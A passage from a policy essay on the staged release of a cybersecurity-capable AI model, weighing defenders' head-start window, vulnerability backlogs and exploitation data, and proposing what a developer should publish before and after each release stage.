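Supporters of staged release argue that other developers will eventually release models with the same dangerous abilities, so the careful developer should give defenders a head start. The length of that head start depends on two dates:

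useful window = first day attackers have a comparable model − first day defenders have one

Suppose defenders receive a model on 1 January and the developer plans to release it fully on 1 May. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards on 1 March, the defenders' head start is 59 days. Keeping the first model restricted through March and April adds little protection.

The Glasswing window may not have closed on 9 June, because Fable 5's filters blocked the most dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic forecast that many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months of 2 June. If so, defenders would have roughly 8 to 14 months from the start of Glasswing, or less if attackers found a reliable way around the filters.

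That may not be enough time to fix everything. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send all 23,019 candidates to maintainers at its early pace of 1,596 in 60 days. The backlog then grew, because between 22 May and 2 November Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day while its models found about 91 new candidates a day. Many candidates will turn out to be minor or mistaken, and Anthropic sends the most serious ones first, so defenders could still remove much of the danger without working through the whole list.

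Defenders can also use the time for work that does not depend on finding particular flaws. Anthropic advised companies to install updates faster, require more than a password to log in, and keep detailed records so they can detect attacks. These measures protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, but companies can adopt them without access to a restricted model, so a public warning might have had much of the same effect.

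It is hard to tell how much of the later activity was due to the delay. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations in June and about 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch attributes some of the increase to better AI models but says greater interest in finding flaws may also have contributed. The count does not measure how many attacks were prevented.

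Evidence from attacks is also ambiguous. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. The number of new flaws that attackers used within a month of publication stayed at around 200. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, concluded that AI mostly added to existing methods of attack in the first half of the year. Restricting Mythos Preview might have helped keep attacks down, or attackers might not have gained much from using it. Many attacks come months after a flaw becomes public, so these figures could still rise.

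Developers may also learn less from a gradual release than its supporters hope. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune in 2025 that learning from deployment works best when developers release models often and change little each time. The last step of GPT-2's release fit that description, because the full model was only slightly more convincing than the one before. If a new model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, experience with the older model is less useful for predicting what will happen next.

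When a developer has more qualified applicants for early access than places, it could test the value of that access more directly by choosing among them at random. It could then compare how quickly the applicants it admitted and those still waiting fix serious flaws over the following weeks. Organisations whose software is too important to wait would have to be admitted first and left out of the comparison.

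### What a developer should publish

Publishing the goals in advance makes it harder for a developer to choose flattering measures later.

| Purpose | Before the release | After each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | What the tests covered, and which problems would delay the next stage | Serious faults found, whether earlier tests had missed them, and how many remain |
| Helping others prepare | Who gets early access, what they should finish, and what they could already do with public models | Flaws confirmed, reported and fixed, the time each step took, and how widely users installed the fixes |
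| Being able to stop | What would stop the release, who would decide, and how quickly the developer could cut off access | Any pauses, leaks or misuse, how long they took to detect, and when a comparable model became public |

Anthropic's dashboard is a good starting point for the second row. It separates possible flaws from confirmed, reported and fixed ones, and defines each count. For every finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the ledger contains a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, so Anthropic can prove what it had found without helping attackers.

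In September, the dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws while the ledger listed 202, and Anthropic had not updated the ledger for more than three months. A developer should update its figures on a fixed schedule and explain any difference between them. It should also ask maintainers how many reports were useful, since a large number of reports can be an achievement but also a burden on maintainers.

A developer should publish the drawbacks of a staged release in the same report, including how many qualified applicants it turned away, how long others waited, and how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. For Glasswing, the drawbacks would include security teams having to defend their systems with weaker models while the selected partners used Mythos Preview.
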